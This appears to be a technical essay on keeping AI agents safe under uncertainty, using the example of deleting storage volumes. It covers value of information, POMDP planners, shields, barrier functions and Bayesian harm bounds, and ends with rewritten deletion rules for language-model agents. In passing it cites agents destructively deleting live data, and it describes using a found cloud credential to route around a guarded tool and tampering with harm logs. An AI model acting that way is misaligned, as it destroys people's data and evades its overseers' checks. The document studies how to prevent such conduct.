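Suppose that deleting an unused volume is worth 5, deleting a live one costs 1,000, a check costs 1, and asking a user who knows the answer costs 3. Declining is worth 0. Of the 8,300 volumes labelled "staging", 200 are live. The average value of each option per volume is:

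- Delete at once: (8,100 × 5 − 200 × 1,000) ÷ 8,300 = −19.2
- Check, and delete only if clear: (7,695 × 5 − 10 × 1,000 − 8,300 × 1) ÷ 8,300 = +2.4
- Ask, and delete only if unused: (8,100 × 5 − 8,300 × 3) ÷ 8,300 = +1.9

The value of information is how much the agent can expect its decision to improve if it learns something before acting. Without a check or an answer, the agent's best option is to decline, which has a value of 0. Ignoring the penalties for checking and asking, a check would be worth 3.4 and an answer 4.9. An answer therefore improves the decision by 1.5 more than a check, but the penalty for asking is 2 larger, so the agent should check first. If the check finds connections, the agent should ask, because about two-thirds of these volumes are still unused and asking is worth 0.4 on average.

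A per-action risk limit of 0.5% leads to the same behaviour. It forbids deletion based on the label alone (2.4% risk) or after a positive check (32%), but allows it after a clear check (0.13%).

The ranking depends heavily on the quality of the check and on the cost of a mistake:

| Situation | Delete at once | Check, delete if clear | Ask | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | −19.2 | **+2.4** | +1.9 | 0 |
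| Check misses 20% of live volumes, not 5% | −19.2 | −1.2 | **+1.9** | 0 |
| Backup makes a mistake cost 20, not 1,000 | **+4.4** | +3.6 | +1.9 | 0 |
| Mistake costs 10,000 | −236 | −8.4 | **+1.9** | 0 |

With the original costs, asking is better than checking if the check misses more than about 7% of live volumes. With the original check, deleting at once is best if a mistake costs less than about 54, and asking is best if it costs more than about 1,460. Declining is never best in the table because the user always knows the answer. If nobody could answer, declining would be best in the second and fourth rows.

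*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to language-model agents. Its method, REVOIR, has a language model list several things the user might mean and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, updates the weights and estimates how good the agent's next action would be. The agent asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for asking, is better than the expected result of acting immediately.

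On a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of user preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it did so with about one-fifth as many questions. It also did about 6% better than an agent that always asked. When users could easily correct the agent afterwards, REVOIR often estimated no benefit from asking first. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt in this way, and they generally asked less as their reasoning effort increased. Language models simulated the users, so the results may not apply to real people.

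### Setting the limit

The risk limit can start from the severity of the harm. If an action gains g when it is safe and loses L when it is not, it is better than declining only if the probability of harm is below g ÷ (g + L). For the storage volume, where g is 5 and L is 1,000, this threshold is 5 ÷ 1,005, or about 0.5%. If the agent can ask a user who knows whether deleting is safe, the threshold falls to 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%, because deleting is better than asking only if its expected loss is smaller than the loss from asking, which is 3.

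L has to include losses to everyone affected, including customers who gain nothing from cheaper storage. It is also often very uncertain. If L could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000, the threshold could be anywhere from 4.8% to 0.05%. With this much uncertainty, the limit should probably be near the strict end of that range, because an unnecessary check or question does little harm compared with the possible loss.

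A single confidence threshold for all of an agent's actions ignores these differences. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticise such thresholds because they need tuning for each task. They propose weighing the expected benefit of a question against the effort it demands of the user, and apply this method to settings from casual games to medical diagnosis. A requirement can do something similar by defining a few classes of action, each with its own limit.

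If the harm is reversible, L is the cost of reversing it. But the agent may not be able to observe whether an action is reversible. Suppose restoring a volume from backup costs 20, but the backup fails 5% of the time, losing the full 1,000. The expected cost of a mistake is then 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 69, which is above the 54 at which checking becomes worthwhile. At PocketOS, the call that deleted the volume also deleted its backups, so a risk limit based on a working backup would have been far too loose.

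The risk limit for each action also depends on the number of actions. The probability that at least one of several harms occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so limiting the risk of each deletion to 0.05 ÷ 1,000, or 0.005%, keeps the chance of any loss in 1,000 deletions to 5% or less. A limit of 0.5% per deletion would allow up to five losses on average. One clear check leaves a 0.13% chance of harm, which meets the 0.5% limit but is 26 times the 0.005% limit.

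### Looking several steps ahead

So far the agent has made one check at most. To plan a longer sequence, it can treat its belief as the state of a new problem. This works because the belief already sums up the history, and the agent always knows its own belief, so the new problem has no hidden state. Its value function, V, satisfies:

V(b) = maxₐ { R(b, a) + Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′) }

R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward, and b′ is the belief after action a and observation o. A check has a negative immediate reward and leaves the volume as it was. Its benefit comes entirely through V(b′), because the agent can make a better choice from the new belief, so the designer does not need to add a bonus for curiosity. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) makes a similar point about robots that must reach a goal without entering unsafe areas. A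 robot that is too unsure of its position cannot confirm that it has arrived or guarantee that it is safe, so the task itself requires it to gather information.

Suppose the storage agent can repeat the connection check at different times, and the results are independent given the volume's true state. After one clear result, deleting the volume is worth 3.70 on average. Checking again, and deleting only if the second result is also clear, is worth 3.68, so a second check seems slightly worse than deleting immediately.

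But that comparison assumes the agent gives up if the second result is positive. With these error rates, one clear and one positive result cancel out and return the agent's belief to 2.4%, where checking again is worthwhile. Including this option raises the value of the second check to 3.81, so the agent should run the second check after all. An agent that looks only one step ahead, as REVOIR does, can miss this kind of benefit.

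Solving the equation for every belief gives a simple policy. The agent should keep checking until one kind of result leads the other by two. It should delete the volume if clear results lead, and leave it alone if positive results lead. The best policy for Kaelbling and colleagues' tiger problem has the same form. The storage volume policy takes 2.2 checks on average and is worth 2.59, compared with 2.43 for a single check. It destroys a live volume about once in 15,000 cases, compared with about once in 830 for a single check.

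When the agent deletes a volume under this policy, the chance that it is live is 0.007%. This is well below the 0.5% limit but slightly above the 0.005% needed for 1,000 deletions. The figure is also correct only if the checks are independent. If the customers are away for a month, every check that month will come back clear, so repeating the check adds almost no information.

### Searching the tree of actions and observations

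Most problems have too many beliefs to solve the equation for all of them. Online planners instead start from the current belief and build a tree that branches on each possible action and then each possible observation. As *Tru-POMDP* (2025) explains, the agent carries out only the first action of the best plan, then observes the result and plans again. The tree grows so quickly that four actions and two observations per step produce about a billion ten-step paths.

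A popular planner called POMCP explores only part of the tree. As *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) describes, it represents the belief at each history by a collection of sampled states, or particles. Sheng and colleagues divide its search into four steps:

1. Pick a particle at random, as a guess at the true state.
2. Move down the tree, choosing at each history h the action a with the highest V(ha) + c√(log N(h) ÷ N(ha)). V is the average result so far, N counts visits, and the second term favours actions that the planner has rarely tried.
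3. On reaching the edge of the tree, add new branches and simulate the rest of the run with a simple policy, such as random actions.
4. Use the result to update the averages and counts along the path.

Sampling can miss rare harms. If a planner draws 200 particles from the belief after a clear check, there is a 77% chance that none represents a live volume, in which case the planner would treat deletion as completely safe. It would need about 2,300 particles for a 95% chance of including at least one live volume. A planner for rare, severe harms should deliberately include the dangerous states and weight them by their probability.

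Many planners for constrained POMDPs turn the cap into a penalty and adjust the penalty's size during the search. Zhitnikov and Indelman point out that these planners are guaranteed to satisfy the cap only once the search has converged, which could take forever, while a real agent has to stop and act. Several of them also apply the cap only from the start of the tree, so the plan doesn't account for the constraints the agent will face when it replans. Unsafe actions tried during the search can also distort the planner's averages. Zhitnikov and Indelman's planner removes unsafe actions from the tree and their contribution from the averages, so whenever it stops, the action it returns is safe according to the tree built so far.

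### Three approaches to planning under a constraint

Wang and colleagues look for a complete plan before the agent starts. Their method, bounded policy synthesis, defines safe beliefs, in which the probability of harm is below one threshold, and goal beliefs, in which the probability of success is above another. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical formulas, finds one sequence of actions and observations that reaches a goal belief by passing only through safe beliefs. The method then works back through the sequence and looks for a safe continuation after every other observation the agent might receive. If it cannot find one, it rules out the beginning of that sequence, and the solver searches for a different sequence. If no candidates remain, the method allows plans to be one step longer.

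The planning method was tested in a simulated kitchen with 24 cells, where a robot had to avoid obstacles in uncertain positions and pick up a cup within 20 steps. There were at least 10²¹ possible plans, but the method needed to check only about 120 in the largest test. Its running time still grew exponentially with the number of obstacles. The step limit is also essential, because no algorithm can solve the general problem without one.

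In *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2023), Zhitnikov and Indelman constrain the sequence of beliefs that the agent will pass through:

Pr( every belief in the sequence gives safety a probability of at least δ ) ≥ 1 − ε

A chance constraint averages over the observations the agent might make, so it can allow a very dangerous belief if that belief is unlikely enough. This rule instead sets separate limits on how dangerous a belief can be (δ) and how often the agent can exceed that limit (ε). If ε is zero, the planner can discard an action as soon as one simulated observation leads to a belief that breaks the δ limit, which saves a lot of computation.

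They compared this planner with a chance-constrained one on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, with δ at 90% and 50 runs of each. When planning one step ahead, the robot collided in 2 runs with the new planner and 19 with the chance-constrained one. With the new planner, it also stayed further from its goal, and its average reward was about 9% worse. When planning two steps ahead, the collision counts were similar, at 5 with the new planner and 7 with the faster of two chance-constrained planners. The new planner's main advantage was then speed, as it took about 80% less planning time than the slower, more exact chance-constrained planner. The large difference in collisions at one step therefore seems to arise mostly because chance constraints work badly with very short plans.

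Sheng and colleagues use conformal prediction to plan for a robot that moves among pedestrians. This statistical method uses a predictor's past errors to construct a region that should contain the truth with a chosen probability. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will go, and the method draws a circle around each prediction. The circle's radius is one of the largest of the last 30 errors, usually the largest if the chosen failure rate is 5%. Whenever a pedestrian ends up outside the circle, the method becomes slightly more cautious. A part of the planner called a shield then removes any action that could bring the robot too close to a circle from any position in its belief support.

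In tests on recorded movements of real pedestrians, with 100 runs in each setting, the target was to keep a safe distance 95% of the time. In the most crowded scene, with 200 pedestrians, an ordinary planner kept a safe distance 89.5% of the time, a shield without the circles 93.1%, and the full method 95.1%. With the full method, planning took 0.35 seconds per step instead of 0.28, but the robot's journey took almost twice as long.

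This guarantee has limits for other kinds of agent. It covers the share of time over a long run, so it allows short periods of much greater danger. The robot can also see where the pedestrians are now, and it learns a moment later how wrong each prediction was. An agent deciding whether to delete a storage volume may not learn of a mistaken deletion for weeks, and if it declines, it may never find out whether the volume was live.

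*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) has a similar weakness, because its guarantee holds on average across planning problems of the same kind but not for each one. Strict limits also need a lot of data. According to Vahs and colleagues, standard conformal prediction requires at least (1 − δ) ÷ δ past examples for a failure rate of δ, which is 199 examples for a limit of 0.5% and 19,999 for 0.005%.

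### What size of problem these planners can handle

Recent planners with explicit risk limits mostly handle small simulated worlds. Pariente and Indelman's test problems covered areas of up to 7 by 7 units, ran for 30 to 50 steps, and allowed four seconds of planning per step. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* describes current POMDP planners as computationally demanding because they rely on so much sampling.

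Vahs and colleagues reach a larger scale by using separate controllers for reaching the goal, staying safe and gathering information. The safety controller can react quickly while the others plan further ahead. Their system chooses actions in real time using beliefs described by more than 10,000 numbers, and they tested it on a physical robot that found its position by bumping into walls. But those numbers describe uncertainty about a few physical quantities, such as position, rather than thousands of unrelated hidden facts.

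For an agent that works with a company's files and software, the lack of a complete model to plan with matters more than speed. A model of one dangerous decision is easy to solve. The storage-volume problem, for example, has two hidden states and four actions, so a spreadsheet is enough. Estimating how often the connection check misses a live volume is harder. If it misses 5% of live volumes, a single check is better than asking, but if it misses 8%, asking is better. A trial on 100 live volumes could not reliably distinguish between these two rates.

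## Proving a requirement in a model and blocking unsafe actions

Planners such as POMCP sample some of the ways a run could go, while a proof covers all of them if the model is right. When part of the state is hidden from the agent, no algorithm can determine, for every model, whether the agent can keep the probability of harm below 1%. But an algorithm can determine whether the agent can reach its goal with no chance of harm, without using the rate at which the connection check misses a live volume.

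### What no algorithm can decide

A question is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Individual cases can still be easy, such as the storage problem with two hidden states. The results below concern runs of unlimited length. If a run has at most 20 steps, there are finitely many plans, and a computer could in principle try them all.

Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, compare three questions about whether an agent can reach a goal:

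| Can the agent reach the goal with a probability… | Any policy | Policies with a small, fixed memory |
|---|---|---|
| of exactly 1? | Decidable, but takes exponential time | NP-complete |
| as close to 1 as anyone likes? | Undecidable | NP-complete |
| of at least a chosen value, such as 0.95? | Undecidable, even approximately | Decidable, possibly harder still |

A computer can quickly verify that a proposed policy keeps an agent out of harmful states but may need a very long time to find such a policy, as with solutions to NP-complete problems. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009), in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, note that whether a policy can avoid these states with a chosen probability is undecidable, although the question is decidable for certainty. They also show that a policy that achieves certainty may need memory that grows exponentially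 with the number of states.

For some requirements, it is undecidable whether an agent can meet them even when the question is only about meeting them with certainty. One example is a rule that the agent may make mistakes at first but must eventually stop making them for good. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) proves that the question becomes decidable if the agent's memory is finite. Whether the agent can meet the requirement with a chosen probability stays undecidable even then, unless the size of the memory is also fixed in advance.

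"Exactly 1" is easier than "as close to 1 as anyone likes". Asadi and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that sees nothing and can either wait or commit. If it commits in the starting state, it fails forever. Each time it waits, it may move to a second state, from which committing succeeds. If the chance of moving is 50%, an agent that waits ten times before committing fails about once in 1,000 runs, and one that waits twenty times fails about once in a million. No number of waits brings the failure rate to zero. Repeating a fallible check on a storage volume likewise reduces the risk without eliminating it.

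### Why belief supports are enough for certainty

Suppose the agent follows some policy, and let p(s) be the probability that it does harm if the true state is s. Its overall probability of harm is then:

Pr(harm) = Σₛ b(s) p(s)

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is zero only if p(s) is zero for every state in the belief support, whatever the weights b(s) are. For example, a policy that is certain to do no harm when the odds between two states are 99 to 1 is also certain to do none when the odds are even. The same argument works for reaching the goal, since an average of probabilities is 1 only if each of them is 1. With a risk limit of 1%, the weights do matter, and the agent can have infinitely many beliefs.

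Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, use this fact to replace the beliefs with their supports. A model with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 supports. The winning region is the set of supports from which some policy is certain to avoid harm and reaches the goal with probability 1. A computer can find it in four steps:

1. List the supports and remove every one that contains a harmful state.
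2. For each remaining support, keep only the actions that lead to a remaining support whatever the agent observes next.
3. Remove a support if, from any one of its states, no sequence of kept actions could lead to the goal.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Step 3 has to examine each state in the support separately. Chatterjee and colleagues show why with an example in which a system moves at random into one of two states that look the same. One is safe forever, and the other eventually leads to failure. Until something fails, the support contains both states. A program that treated "failure" and "no failure yet" as two outcomes with fixed odds at every step would calculate that failure was certain, although the system may be in the safe state.

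### Three volumes, one of them live

Suppose there are three storage volumes, A, B and C, and exactly one is live. The agent's goal is to delete one of the unused volumes. It can inspect a volume or delete it. Before any deletion, there are three possible states and seven supports:

| Volumes that could be the live one | Safe deletions | With an exact inspection | With an inspection that can err either way |
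|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | Winning | Winning |
| B | A, C | Winning | Winning |
| C | A, B | Winning | Winning |
| A or B | C | Winning | Winning |
| A or C | B | Winning | Winning |
| B or C | A | Winning | Winning |
| A, B or C | None | Winning | Removed |

The agent starts in the last row, where any deletion could destroy live data, so step 2 leaves only the inspections. If the inspection is exact, inspecting A shows either that A is live or that the live volume is B or C. Both supports allow a safe deletion, so one inspection is always enough.

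If the inspection sometimes misses a live volume and sometimes raises a false alarm, any of the three volumes could still be live after either result. Inspecting therefore leaves the support unchanged and the agent cannot reach the goal, so step 3 removes this support. The other six supports are still winning, but the agent cannot reach them.

This verdict is strict. If the inspection errs 5% of the time in each direction, three clear results in a row for volume A reduce the chance that it is live from 33% to 0.007%. With more inspections, the agent can get as close to certainty as anyone likes, but it can't reach it.

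An inspection that errs in only one direction is much more useful. If it raises false alarms but never misses a live volume, a clear result is conclusive, and an agent that keeps cycling through the three volumes will eventually get one. With a 5% false alarm rate, the agent needs more than two inspections only 3.4% of the time. But if a false alarm on a given volume recurs at every inspection, the agent could get stuck, and the model would need extra states to represent that.

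### Using the winning region at run time

A shield can use the winning region to filter an agent's actions. It updates the belief support after each action and observation. Before the next action, it looks up where each option could lead and blocks any that could take the belief support outside the winning region. The agent can choose any of the remaining actions.

With the exact inspection, the shield at first blocks all three deletions and allows all three inspections. If the agent inspects A and finds it unused, the shield allows the deletion of A and still blocks those of B and C. The guarantee holds however the agent makes its choices, even if they are random.

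A shield that only has to prevent harm can block every action. Carr and colleagues therefore use shields that also keep the agent out of states from which it could no longer reach its goal. But a shield cannot make the agent move towards the goal, and an agent with an exact inspection could keep inspecting forever. If the agent keeps trying every allowed action, it reaches the goal with probability 1, but there is no upper bound on how long this takes.

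### Experiments with shields

Carr and colleagues tested shields in six simulated environments, using agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. All six hide part of the state:

| Environment | Task | States | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Cross a maze of traps from an uncertain starting point | 37 | 2 s |
| Refuel | Cross a grid without running out of fuel, using noisy readings | 270 | 6 s |
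| Rocks | Find out which rocks are valuable and deliver one | 331 | 19 s |
| Evade | Reach a door while escaping a faster robot | 4,232 | 142 s |
| Intercept | Catch a robot before it leaves the grid | 4,705 | 116 s |
| Avoid | Reach a corner without meeting patrolling robots | 5,976 | 167 s |

Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes. Averaged across the six environments, a standard learning algorithm without a shield broke the safety rule in 3,153 episodes during training and 1,023 afterwards, while the same algorithm with a shield never broke it. The shielded result follows from the theorem because the shields used correct models of the simulated worlds, so the experiment is better evidence about learning than about safety.

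Most of the shielded agents also learned faster, because they did not keep crashing before they found the goal. In Obstacle, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield and reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. The effect was small in Evade, where even a shielded random agent reached the door only 8% of the time. In Refuel, the shield made results worse when episodes were very short, because shielded agents ran out of time while unshielded agents often got across by risking an empty tank.

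Telling the agent its belief support without blocking any actions did not make it safe. In one Obstacle run, an unshielded agent moved south because this was a very good move from some of the positions it might have been in. The same move led to a trap from another possible position, and the agent hit the trap.

The researchers also switched the shield off after 1,000 episodes to see what the agent had learned from it. Switching it off suddenly led to 1,867 violations during training and 502 afterwards, while switching it off gradually led to only 27 and 5. Training with a shield can evidently teach an agent most of the right behavior, but safety is no longer guaranteed once the shield is removed.

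The main obstacle to larger models is the number of supports. Ten volumes, each of which may or may not be live, have 1,024 possible states and about 10³⁰⁸ possible supports. Junges and colleagues avoid listing them all by working backwards from the goal, using a solver for logical formulas to look for simple policies that reach supports already known to be winning. Their method can handle models with billions of supports. It may find only part of the winning region, in which case the shield blocks more actions than necessary but is still safe.

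Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide the model into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid. Each part includes the states just outside its border, so that its shield can block harmful moves across the border. At run time, the agent may take an action only if the shields for all the parts allow it. The table gives some of their results, with a time limit of 100,000 seconds, or a little over a day:

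| Environment | States in the whole model | One shield | Shield in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Obstacle | 401 | Timed out | 1,605 s |
| Refuel | 1,201 | 816 s | 150 s |
| Evade | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Evade | 16,391 | Timed out | 1,609 s |
| Intercept | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Intercept | 49,235 | Timed out | 4,601 s |

The paper describes this as an improvement of two orders of magnitude in environment size. Its state counts suggest a factor of about five, although the largest version of Evade was too big for the program to count. Agents with the divided shield had no violations and succeeded in 95% of runs after training, the same as with a single shield. During training, they succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 90% with a single shield. The researchers chose the divisions by hand, which is easy for a grid but would be harder for a company's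 software.

### Barrier functions

Since a shield of this kind ignores probabilities, it is of little use where every check can err. Barrier functions offer an alternative that works with beliefs and a risk limit. A barrier function h gives each belief a safety margin, which is zero or more if the belief is acceptable. For the storage agent, h(b) could be the risk limit r minus the probability that the agent has destroyed any live volume so far. The rule for each action is:

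h(b′) ≥ (1 − k) h(b)

Here b′ is the belief after the action, and k is a number between 0 and 1. Each action can use up at most a share k of the remaining margin, so a margin that starts above zero never falls below zero.

Suppose r is 0.5%, k is one half, and each deletion follows a clear check that leaves a 0.13% chance of harm. The first deletion reduces the margin from 0.50% to 0.37%, and the second to 0.24%. A third would reduce it to 0.11%, which is less than half of 0.24%, so the rule forbids it. The total risk after three deletions would still have been under 0.5%, but the rule makes the agent more careful as it approaches the limit.

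*Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues, 2019) uses this rule as a filter. If the planned action passes, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the safe action whose immediate reward is closest to that of the planned one. In the paper's simulation, a drone and two ground robots searched for a sample, and one of the ground robots had to have at least a 95% chance of entering passable terrain with each move. The filter rejected a planned move towards dangerous ground, so the robot took a longer route and still collected the sample. The unfiltered plan also succeeded, so the simulation shows that the filter works as intended but doesn't show that it prevents accidents.

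The filter as described computes the next belief from one given observation, but an agent usually has to act before it knows what it will observe. To guarantee the margin, the filter would have to test every observation that could follow the action.

*Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, by Ahmadi and colleagues, covers all observations with a proof made in advance. The proof needs a function called a barrier certificate, which is negative at the initial belief, positive at every belief that breaks the risk limit, and never increases whatever the agent does or observes. If such a function exists, the agent can never reach a belief that breaks the limit. No such function exists for an agent that is free to delete a live volume, so the proof has to assume a fixed policy. The search for a certificate can fail even when the policy is safe, so a failed search reveals very little. Because the method doesn't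 have to settle every case, it can be useful even though the general question is undecidable.

Both methods need the probabilities in the model, and an error in those probabilities can make an unsafe action pass.

### When the model leaves something out

Shields based on supports need less information, but they too depend on the model. Suppose volumes A and B are both live, but the model allows for only one live volume. The agent inspects A and correctly finds it live. Under the model, this means B and C are unused, so the shield, working as designed, allows the agent to delete B, which destroys customer data.

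If the agent had also inspected B, the result would have contradicted the model, because no state in the model has two live volumes, and the belief support would have become empty. An empty support proves that the model is wrong, so a shield should respond by blocking every irreversible action and alerting someone. But this catches only errors that lead to an observation that is impossible in the model.

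Including too much in a model is safer than including too little. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield built only to prevent harm remains valid even if the model contains transitions that never happen. If the shield must also guarantee that the agent can reach its goal, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, since otherwise the plan might rely on one that never happens. If the model omits a real transition, neither guarantee holds. At PocketOS, deleting the volume also deleted its backups, so a model in which the backups survived would have omitted a real transition.

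However, adding possibilities to the model can make the shield too restrictive. For example, if the model allows an unused volume to come into use at any moment, the shield blocks every deletion, even after an exact inspection, unless the agent can first lock the volume against new connections.

### A bound on harm when the model is uncertain

An agent can consider many models instead of relying on one. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) call each model a theory and use Bayes' rule to weight it by how plausible it was at the start and how well it predicts the observations. They then judge each action by the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. If the true theory is among the plausible ones, the real probability of harm cannot be higher than the probability under that pessimistic theory.

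Suppose a storage agent has three theories about its connection check. The weights, which are invented, already take account of a clear result for the volume in question:

| Theory | Weight | Chance that the volume is live |
|---|---|---|
| The check misses 5% of live volumes | 90% | 0.13% |
| The check misses 20% of live volumes | 9% | 0.52% |
| The check is broken and always reports "clear" | 1% | 2.4% |

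The weighted average, 0.19%, would meet a risk limit of 0.5%, but the most pessimistic theory's figure, 2.4%, would exceed it. A single positive result from the check, on any volume, would rule out the broken-check theory, but the next most pessimistic figure, 0.52%, would still be slightly over the limit.

To decide which theories count as plausible, Bengio and colleagues rank them by weight and keep a theory if its weight is at least a chosen percentage, the cut-off, of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. For the three theories here, the weights are 100%, 9.1% and 1% of that total. A cut-off of 10% would keep only the first theory and allow the deletion, while 5% would keep the first two and forbid it.

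Under the theorem, the cut-off must be smaller than the acceptable failure rate of the bound multiplied by the initial weight of the true theory. For example, if the true theory starts with a weight of 10%, the chance that its weight ever falls below 0.5%, a twentieth of its initial value, is at most 5%. With any cut-off below 0.5%, there is therefore a probability of at least 95% that the true theory stays in the plausible set throughout and the bound holds at every step. The observations do not have to be independent. If they are independent draws from a fixed source, a simpler bound holds once there are enough of them, but the theorem does not specify the number needed.

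Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a gambling machine with ten arms, which exploded if a payout was too high. The agent had to learn from the payouts which arms were dangerous, in 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps. With a very low cut-off, the safeguard blocked nearly everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a high one, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. With cut-offs in between, it did about as well as a safeguard that used the weighted average. A high cut-off also usually underestimated the risk of arms with a 50% chance of exploding, where underestimates mattered most.

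Even a safeguard that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when the risk limit was 10% per action, because 25 actions at that limit carry a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The proof assumes that the true theory is on the list, that the list is countable (its members can be numbered one by one), and that harm is a yes-or-no event to which each theory assigns a probability. The experiment met these assumptions by design. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned forum essay about the paper, argues that the first assumption undermines the guarantee. Confirming it would require showing that the system's picture of the world is adequate, which is most of the problem the bound was meant to solve.

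The essay adds that the bound offers nothing if the true theory is missing, which is nearly right. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent observations, the weights then concentrate on the theories that predict the observations best. But a theory can predict an agent's observations very well and still be wrong about harm, particularly when the harm depends on a fact the agent cannot observe.

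Bengio and colleagues discuss one such case, in which an agent could tamper with the record of harm. While the log works, the theories "harm occurred" and "the log shows harm" predict the same observations, so no amount of data can separate them. A low enough cut-off is likely to keep both theories in the plausible set. If tampering counts as harmful under the first theory, the safeguard can block the first attempt, before any evidence of tampering exists.

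### What carries over to language-model agents

None of these experiments involves a language model. An agent that can run any command on a company's computers has no list of states or transitions from which to build supports. Its observations are mostly text, which can be out of date or false, so there is usually some possible state in which the evidence is misleading and deletion does harm. A shield that had to prevent harm in every such state would block almost every useful action.

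The Bayesian approach does not yet solve this problem. Bengio and colleagues list six open problems, including how to compute the weights for realistic theories, how to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into an event that can be assigned a probability, and how to prevent excessive caution. They also plan to use a neural network to estimate the risk, and ask how to stop the agent from learning to exploit the network's mistakes.

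The methods are more practical for a single dangerous tool. Suppose a company provides a deletion tool and wants to be sure that every deletion is authorised and recoverable. The model needs two hidden facts: whether the owner has approved this deletion, and whether a tested backup exists where the deletion cannot affect it. That gives four states and 15 supports, and deletion is safe only in the support where both facts are known to be true. If the company's records show without error whether each fact is true, a short program outside the language model can track the support and block the call in the other 14.

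This does not remove all harm, because the volume may still turn out to be live and restoring it may take a day. But it replaces a fact that the agent can only estimate with two that it can look up. The proof assumes nothing about how the language model reasons, since the program treats it as free to request anything at any time. However, the proof covers only requests that go through the tool. If the agent can also find a password for the cloud provider's own interface, it can delete the volume from there, and that transition is missing from the model of the tool.

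## Writing rules for language-model agents

A program that guards a single deletion tool can look up two facts and block the call if either is missing. Much of what a language-model agent does is not checked this way. Its developers instead give it instructions in ordinary language, such as "Do not delete production data", meaning data in the systems that customers rely on. This no-harm rule gives the agent no guidance when it does not know whether the data is production data. An agent that mistakes a production database for a test database, as Claude Opus 5 did in Antipov's report, has no reason to think that the rule applies.

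A more useful rule refers to things the agent can observe. Whoever writes it can work out the probabilities in advance, with a small model like the one for storage volumes, and tell the agent only which evidence is good enough to act on, so the agent never has to calculate them itself.

### From a harm condition to a rule

The rule should start by identifying the consequential action by its effect. An agent can destroy the data on a volume by deleting the volume, reformatting the disk, overwriting the files or setting an expiry date. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that an organisation should specify in its policy which actions are high-impact and tie that decision to specific tools. If the model decides from the wording of a request, it can misjudge what is sensitive, and someone can persuade it to treat a risky action as routine.

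The next step is to list the hidden facts. This involves using the harm condition H(s, a) to find two states in which the same action is harmful in one and harmless in the other, then noting how the states differ. For the volume, the list includes whether anyone uses it, whether its owner has approved the deletion, whether a backup would survive, and whether it is the volume the requester meant. The list doesn't need to include whether the agent is in a test, because a default can cover that. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, a model should act as if its side effects are real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if it is probably in a test.

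Each hidden fact then needs evidence that can settle it. Evidence helps only if it would probably have looked different had the fact been different, and a working credential fails this test for authorisation. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the owner has approved a deletion. The password opens the account whether or not the owner has approved, so both likelihoods in Bayes' rule are 1 and the chance is still 30% after the agent logs in. The rule should therefore state that a working credential does not show authorisation, unless it is a single-use credential that the platform issues only after the owner approves a particular deletion. Such a credential records the approval.

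Evidence also goes out of date. With the earlier figures for the storage volume, the chance that it is live passes a 0.5% risk limit about 22 minutes after a connection test comes back clear, so it would be reasonable to rely on the test for 15 minutes. An approval lasts longer, but it should lapse if the volume changes owner or gets a new use.

Finally, the rule has to state what the agent does when evidence is missing. It must specify which check to run, whom to ask, and what to do if the check fails or nobody answers, rather than just tell the agent to be careful.

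### "Do not delete production data", rewritten

| Hidden fact | Evidence that settles it | How fresh | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the volume that the requester meant? | The request gives its identifier, which matches the platform's record | At the time of the call | Ask the requester for the identifier |
| Is anyone using it? | A connection test on this volume comes back clear | 15 minutes | Run the test once; if it fails or finds connections, ask the owner |
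| Has the owner approved? | A written approval that names this volume, from the owner in the company's register | Given for this task, with no change of owner or use since | Ask the owner and wait |
| Could the company get the data back? | A copy that the deletion cannot reach and that someone has restored successfully | Newer than the last change to the volume | Make and test a copy, or hand over |

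The instruction that goes with the table could read:

> Deleting a volume means making any of its contents unreadable, with any command. Delete a volume only if you have all four pieces of evidence. A name, a label, a working credential or the requester's belief that the volume is unused does not replace any of them. If one is missing, take the step listed for it. If it is still missing, leave the volume alone, report what is missing, and continue with work that does not depend on the deletion. Do not treat the lack of a reply as approval. Treat every system as live unless its operator has told you that it is a sandbox.

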